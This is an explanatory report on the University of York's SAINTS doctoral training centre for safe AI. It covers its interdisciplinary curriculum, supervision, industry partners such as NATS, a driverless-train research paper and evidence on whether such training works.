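This structure is largely multidisciplinary, with a specialist in charge of each subject. One advantage is that a law student learns law from a lawyer whose work has featured in argument before the UK Supreme Court. But somebody also has to connect the subjects, and Paterson does some of this through the shared modules. Laura Fearnley, a moral philosopher who co-leads the centre's research, has the job of helping to keep its interdisciplinary work in line with its wider goals, according to the University of York's *Meet Dr Laura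 Fearnley* (2025). The research lead, Jo Iacovides, studies how people interact with computers, a subject that draws on more than one discipline.

Morgan thinks the legal training should prepare lawyers to take part in the future of AI as "informed and creative participants", and not just as obstacles or compliance checkers. A lawyer who is involved early in designing the screening service, instead of objecting to the finished design, can suggest that the hospital log each retraining, so that a patient's lawyer could later find out who approved it.

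### Responsible AI

Chubb's part of the training covers the students' own conduct as researchers. This is different from the ethics of AI systems in general, such as whether the screening update was fair. In responsible-AI training, a researcher studying the update's fairness would consider whether the patients agreed to the use of their scans, who could be harmed by the findings, and whether anybody has spoken to the people affected.

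According to the University of York, Chubb wanted students to conduct their research responsibly, serve the public interest and respond to the needs of different stakeholders. Chubb planned to help them with two kinds of document, a responsible-AI action plan and a reflection on a secondment with one of the centre's partners. Chubb doesn't describe the documents' contents, but their names suggest that students first plan how to meet these aims and later consider what happened when they tried to work responsibly at the partner organisation.

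If every student has to write these documents, as Chubb's description implies, the computer scientists must keep thinking about the social side of their own projects after the introductory courses end. This is York's closest counterpart to the programming requirement. A plan is worth having if it sometimes leads a student to change the project, but students may come to treat it as a form to fill in, which is also how safety cases go wrong.

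### Supervisors and the thesis

In its bid, York promised "multidisciplinary supervision teams" that would include experts from industry. The staff roles suggest how York assembles such a team for the law graduate. Morgan coordinates the law supervisors. Wilson helps select projects, recommends AI supervisors and advises teams on the technology, according to the University of York. York doesn't say how many supervisors each student has, or whether they must come from different departments.

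"Multidisciplinary" is probably the right word for this training, because a law supervisor and an AI supervisor can each read the chapters they understand and leave the rest to the other. The student is then the only person who has to make the whole thesis fit together. That may be good training, but it is a lot to ask of the least experienced member of the team. It would help if the supervisors met the student together and argued with each other.

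After the first six months, the law graduate spends more and more time on team research and the thesis, and also does a research exchange at a partner organisation. Their research question will probably change during this period. Morgan tells new researchers that their ideas will develop from their first-year instincts and they shouldn't be afraid to revisit earlier assumptions.

When writing the thesis, the law graduate may feel torn between working across disciplines and meeting the expectations of their own field. York wants its researchers to become leaders "within their discipline", and a law graduate who hopes for an academic career will need other lawyers to respect the work. A chapter reporting an experiment on the screening service might impress the engineers but leave a law examiner unsure why it is there. The safe choice would be a conventional law thesis with a well-informed chapter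 on the technology. York would have trained a better lawyer, but the thesis would fail the test of taking the engineer away.

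## Research, work with partners, and the evidence so far

SAINTS relies on its partners for access to places York doesn't run, such as hospitals and airports. According to the University of York, the centre has more than thirty partners, including international companies, government organisations, regulators and charities.

### What the partners provide

The most useful thing a partner can offer is probably a research exchange, in which a doctoral researcher spends part of the PhD working at the organisation. Many of the regulators and policy bodies have offered to host exchanges, and Lloyd's Register Foundation plans to include such secondments in its work with SAINTS. Partners also provide real data and case studies, give guest lectures and let students use their facilities. Where possible, someone from a partner organisation acts as a mentor.

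Some partners may hire the graduates. The University of York told applicants for 2025 that "many" partners expected to offer jobs, but its current programme page now refers to "some".

The partners benefit too. They helped York design the programme around the skills they look for, and MacIntosh's job includes supporting their recruitment. UKRI's *Postgraduate Research Student Career Development in the UK* (2026) found that employers vary in how well they understand the value of doctoral graduates, and that doctoral researchers have a narrow view of what they can offer. An exchange could help with both problems, because the employer sees a researcher at work and the researcher learns which of their skills an employer wants.

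### The example of NATS

NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, handles about 2.5 million flights in a typical year. Its systems need approval and continual assessment, so it must show that an AI system is safe before using it for anything important. Sarah Dow, a research and development manager at NATS, told the University of York that being able to develop and assure such systems will be "essential".

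NATS already uses some machine learning. Dow thinks AI could also help to predict conflicts between aircraft, reduce delays and fit drones into existing airspace. It might take over routine tasks so that controllers can concentrate on harder decisions. This is why Dow values the centre's emphasis on human-centred AI. In a joint project called WIZARD, NATS and York have prototyped a way for controllers and AI to work as a team.

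Suppose a doctoral researcher studies a tool that detects when two aircraft are on converging paths and suggests to the controller that one of them turn. An engineer could use recorded traffic to measure how often the suggestions are right, but it also matters whether controllers keep checking them. York could test student volunteers in a simulator, but they would be a poor substitute for professional controllers, who work for NATS.

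NATS's offer in return is less specific. Dow advised students to stay in regular touch with partners because this can lead to "collaborative opportunities, resources, and potential career pathways", but didn't promise any particular data or number of placements.

### Could partners narrow the research?

Dow wants research with "industrial applicability and real-world value". Most safety engineers want that too, but that aim favours some questions over others. Dow once led a project on the gaps between aircraft at airports, which became part of a tool that Heathrow introduced in 2018. The tool spaces arrivals safely while maximising runway capacity. A researcher who helped to assure the next version would be very useful to NATS, but one who asked whether an airport should keep the larger gaps and accept fewer flights might find it harder to interest a partner.

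Partners can have this effect without interfering in anyone's work. Projects have to fit the available data, and partners supply some of it, so a question that no partner has data on is less likely to become a thesis. Students who hope to work for a partner also have a reason not to embarrass it.

The centre's public funding from UKRI reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it, because York's extra recruitment round in 2025 depended on further support from partners. The regulators and charities among the partners should also help, as their interests differ from those of companies.

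The responsible-AI reflection is York's closest thing to a published safeguard. It might lead a student to notice that a partner had steered the project, but it comes after the secondment and gives the student no power to resist. York doesn't appear to have published rules for SAINTS on who owns the results of an exchange or whether a partner can delay publication, though its contracts with partners may well cover both.

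The University of Leeds has a stronger arrangement at AI-Medical, its doctoral centre for AI in medical diagnosis and care. *How can we involve Patients?* (Syversen, Umney, Howell and colleagues, 2025) explains that students there choose from projects approved by the centre's board, which includes a patient representative as well as academics, clinicians and students. One student observed that clinicians often want efficiency while patients want caution, and a board without a patient could easily miss that difference. York could similarly give a controller or a passenger a say in which air traffic projects go ahead.

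### A paper on driverless trains

The clearest published research from SAINTS so far is *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (Hunter, McDermid and colleagues, October 2025). It covers how a machine-learning system could learn to drive a train when there is little suitable data. Existing railway datasets contain labelled images, but not the signal states and timetables that the system also needs in order to decide what to do.

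The images may not be good enough either. British train drivers should be able to see a signal for between four and eight seconds before they pass it, which at 125 mph means seeing it from 220 to 440 metres away. The researchers filmed green signals from 400 metres, but software based on OSDaR23, a public railway dataset, produced no valid detections.

Their solution is to model one route at a time, much as human drivers learn a route before working on it, rather than build a system that can drive anywhere. They divide the journey into states, such as cruising and braking. The train moves from one state to another at a "milestone", such as the edge of a platform coming into view.

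The experiment tested whether knowing the current state helps to predict the next movement of the power and brake controls. The baseline was naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that treats each observation as independent evidence. The researchers added a weight to each observation, so that the score for a possible control input *I* became:

score(*I*) = P(*I*) × P(*o*₁ | *I*)^*w*₁ × P(*o*₂ | *I*)^*w*₂ × …

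P(*I*) is how common the input is, and P(*o* | *I*) is how likely an observation, such as the current speed, would be if that input came next. Suppose the current speed is twice as likely before braking as before coasting. With a weight of 1, as in ordinary naive Bayes, this doubles the score for braking relative to coasting. With a weight of 1.5, it multiplies it by about 2.8, and with a weight of 0, the speed has no effect. A railway professional who knew the route helped set the weights for each state. While cruising, for example, speed and the speed limit each had a weight of 1.5, and acceleration had a weight of 0.1.

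The team ran a train simulator 25 times between Swalwell Junction and Newcastle, which produced over two million data points. Hunter and colleagues report roughly these accuracies:

| State | Naive Bayes | With weights | With weights and previous inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 65–75% | 80% | 90% |
| Acknowledging a signal warning | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Engine check | 65% | 60% | 85% |
| Braking | 85% | 95–99% | 82–99% |
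| Speeding up | 85% | 95–99% | 82–99% |

The weights helped in three of the five states. Adding the previous inputs helped a lot in cruising and engine checks, but made the results for braking and speeding up less consistent.

This is a promising result on a small problem. The professional and the researchers tuned the weights to get the best results on this route, and the paper doesn't describe separate runs kept for testing, so the method might do worse on new journeys. Accuracy here means predicting the next control input, which isn't the same as driving safely. A system that is wrong 10% of the time might be slightly slow to accelerate, or it might fail to brake. A simulator always tracks where the train is and what it just did, but the team has struggled to reproduce that memory in experiments outside the simulator.

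SAINTS can take only part of the credit for the paper. The acknowledgements cite the centre's grant for "some of the co-authors", but only one of the five, Poppy Fynes, lists SAINTS as an affiliation. Fynes's discipline isn't stated. Hunter, McDermid and Burton belong to York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, and Mia Dempster to the law school at Leeds Beckett University, though the paper contains no legal argument. The railway professional provided the outside expertise that the paper couldn't have done without.

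Siemens Mobility, which makes trains and signalling, supported the work, and ASLEF, the train drivers' union, cooperated with it. This mix is encouraging because a manufacturer and a drivers' union are unlikely to want the same things from automation.

No other paper, including any from 2026, is known to acknowledge the SAINTS grant, though some may. Habli, the centre's director, co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, but that doesn't show that the doctoral programme produced the paper.

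### AI and older people

Prenika Anand researches AI and older adults, and the University of York's *Mental Health Technology Workshop* (2025) describes the focus of her PhD as assisted living. A sensor that detects falls in an older person's flat, for example, could work perfectly and still make the resident feel watched, or make a daughter anxious every time it sends an alert. An engineer who counted only missed falls would judge the sensor safe despite these effects.

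Anand presents a podcast for the centre, *The Silver lAIning*. Five full episodes, about four and a half hours in all, came out between October 2025 and February 2026. She calls it a chance to learn "from, with, and for" the people central to her research. The first guest was Dianne Willcocks, a social scientist who has worked on older people's rights for more than 40 years. The second was Margaret Colling, a former librarian who served on the People's Panel on AI, a group of 11 members of the public who made recommendations about AI in 2023. In the third episode, Colin Paterson of SAINTS and Debbie Paterson, who works in healthcare finance, talked about their experience as carers and whether assistive technology makes people feel psychologically assured.

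In the second-to-last episode, Habli and Fearnley discussed whether a system can be safe without an ethical foundation, and why assistive technologies should count as safety-critical. In the last, Magda Osman, a decision scientist at Leeds, discussed how hard it is to define psychological harm and to protect people from it by law. This matters for Anand's thesis because Fearnley and Habli have argued elsewhere that the meaning of AI safety is already widening to include milder harms. She will need to explain why a resident's unease is a safety problem and not only a matter of which sensor to buy.

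The podcast is good public engagement and probably useful preparation for research, but it isn't a set of findings. Two of its five episodes feature the centre's own staff.

### Does this kind of training work?

No SAINTS researcher has completed the full programme. A full-time researcher who started in September 2024 will finish around 2028, so there is no evidence yet about what jobs graduates get or whether they make AI systems safer. There also appears to be no independent evaluation of SAINTS. The best evidence comes from similar programmes elsewhere.

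The most relevant study is probably Cramman, Eerola and colleagues' *Broadening horizons* (2025), which followed students through seven months of intensive interdisciplinary training. York concentrates its taught courses in a similar period, six months. The researchers combined students' comments with numerical data, analysed with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether the same people's scores have changed. They found strong evidence that the programme had helped students develop teamworking skills and see the benefits of working across several sites.

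The abstract doesn't give the number of students, but it was probably small because doctoral centres are small. The study also used contribution analysis, a method for judging whether a programme plausibly helped to cause a change. This is weaker than comparing the students with similar people who didn't take the course, since most people get better at teamwork after seven months of doing it.

The programme was probably SOFI2, a centre that Durham, Edinburgh and Leeds run together. Durham University's *Current projects* lists three of the paper's authors as SOFI2's evaluators. SOFI2 CDT's *SOFI CDT Management Team* shows that its supervisors come mostly from the sciences, engineering and mathematics, but also from a business school. If the programme was SOFI2, the finding on teamwork should apply partly to York, where an engineer and a philosopher may agree less than a chemist and a physicist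 would about what an experiment can prove. The finding about several sites matters less, since York's researchers mostly work in one building.

*Lessons Learned from the RAICAM Doctoral Network Research Sprints* is closer to York's subject, because RAICAM trains doctoral researchers in autonomous systems. In two sprints, or short projects, one in Italy and one in France, teams developed and tested solutions to practical problems. The paper reports that structured training improved collaboration and adaptability, but it also identifies things to improve. York's "grand challenges" are similar, so the results are mildly encouraging for them. But there were only two sprints, and working well together on a robot doesn't show that people could write an interdisciplinary thesis.

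The Leeds paper gives a better account of what can go wrong. Ten of AI-Medical's roughly 50 students wrote it with the patient representative from the board. They described how they had involved patients and the public, such as by pitching their projects to a panel of patients, and informally collected quotes from one another. Most of their experiences were good. They became more confident and better at explaining their work, and some changed their projects. One student said that consulting patients before collecting data would have prevented some problems.

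Others worried about tokenism. A student developing tools for pathologists, who rarely meet patients, couldn't see where patients fitted in. Another said involvement could feel like "a box-ticking exercise" when an ethics application required it. Students also benefited unequally, because much depended on their supervisor's experience. Syversen and colleagues recommend early training, a dedicated budget and an experienced member of staff to organise involvement.

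The students were writing about their own centre, and the ten who chose to write were probably keener than the other forty, so their praise is weak evidence. Their complaints are more convincing. The lessons apply directly to a project like Anand's, and they also suggest that York shouldn't expect much from a compulsory responsible-AI plan if the student's supervisor has no interest in it.

Oxford's centre for health data science asked doctoral researchers to apply ethics to their own projects before York did. *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (Yuan, Vanea and colleagues, 2020) describes how its students took three lecture courses, assessed the ethical impact of four first-year projects and then did the same for their doctoral research. The only evidence that this worked was reflections by two second-year students, who wrote the paper with two of their teachers. Both reflections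 were thoughtful, and one student made the useful point that people trained to look for optimal solutions find it hard when an ethical question has none. But the reflections can't show that the training changed what anyone did, and Yuan, Vanea and colleagues acknowledge that "we will have to wait and see". The Oxford students also came mainly from mathematics, statistics and computer science, so we can learn little from their experience about teaching AI to philosophers.

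### Official reviews

The research councils have reviewed doctoral training several times, but none of the reviews settles whether centres like SAINTS work better than ordinary PhDs. The closest is the *Cohort Training Review* (2022) by NERC, the environmental science council, which gathered views through a survey and roundtables with directors, administrators and students. These people know the programmes well, but few can have done both kinds of PhD.

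The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) ran workshops, a survey and student focus groups for its own review (EPSRC, 2021). It wanted to know which skills and experiences its funding should support "regardless of investment mechanism", so it wasn't trying to compare centres with other kinds of funding.

A 2020 evidence review, later published by the social science council (ESRC, 2024), found that collaborative doctoral training was growing, but that programmes often didn't formally assess the extra skills that funders and employers value. York is well placed to do better because its selection day already includes team activities. Repeating them after the first six months would give a rough measure of whether its researchers had improved.
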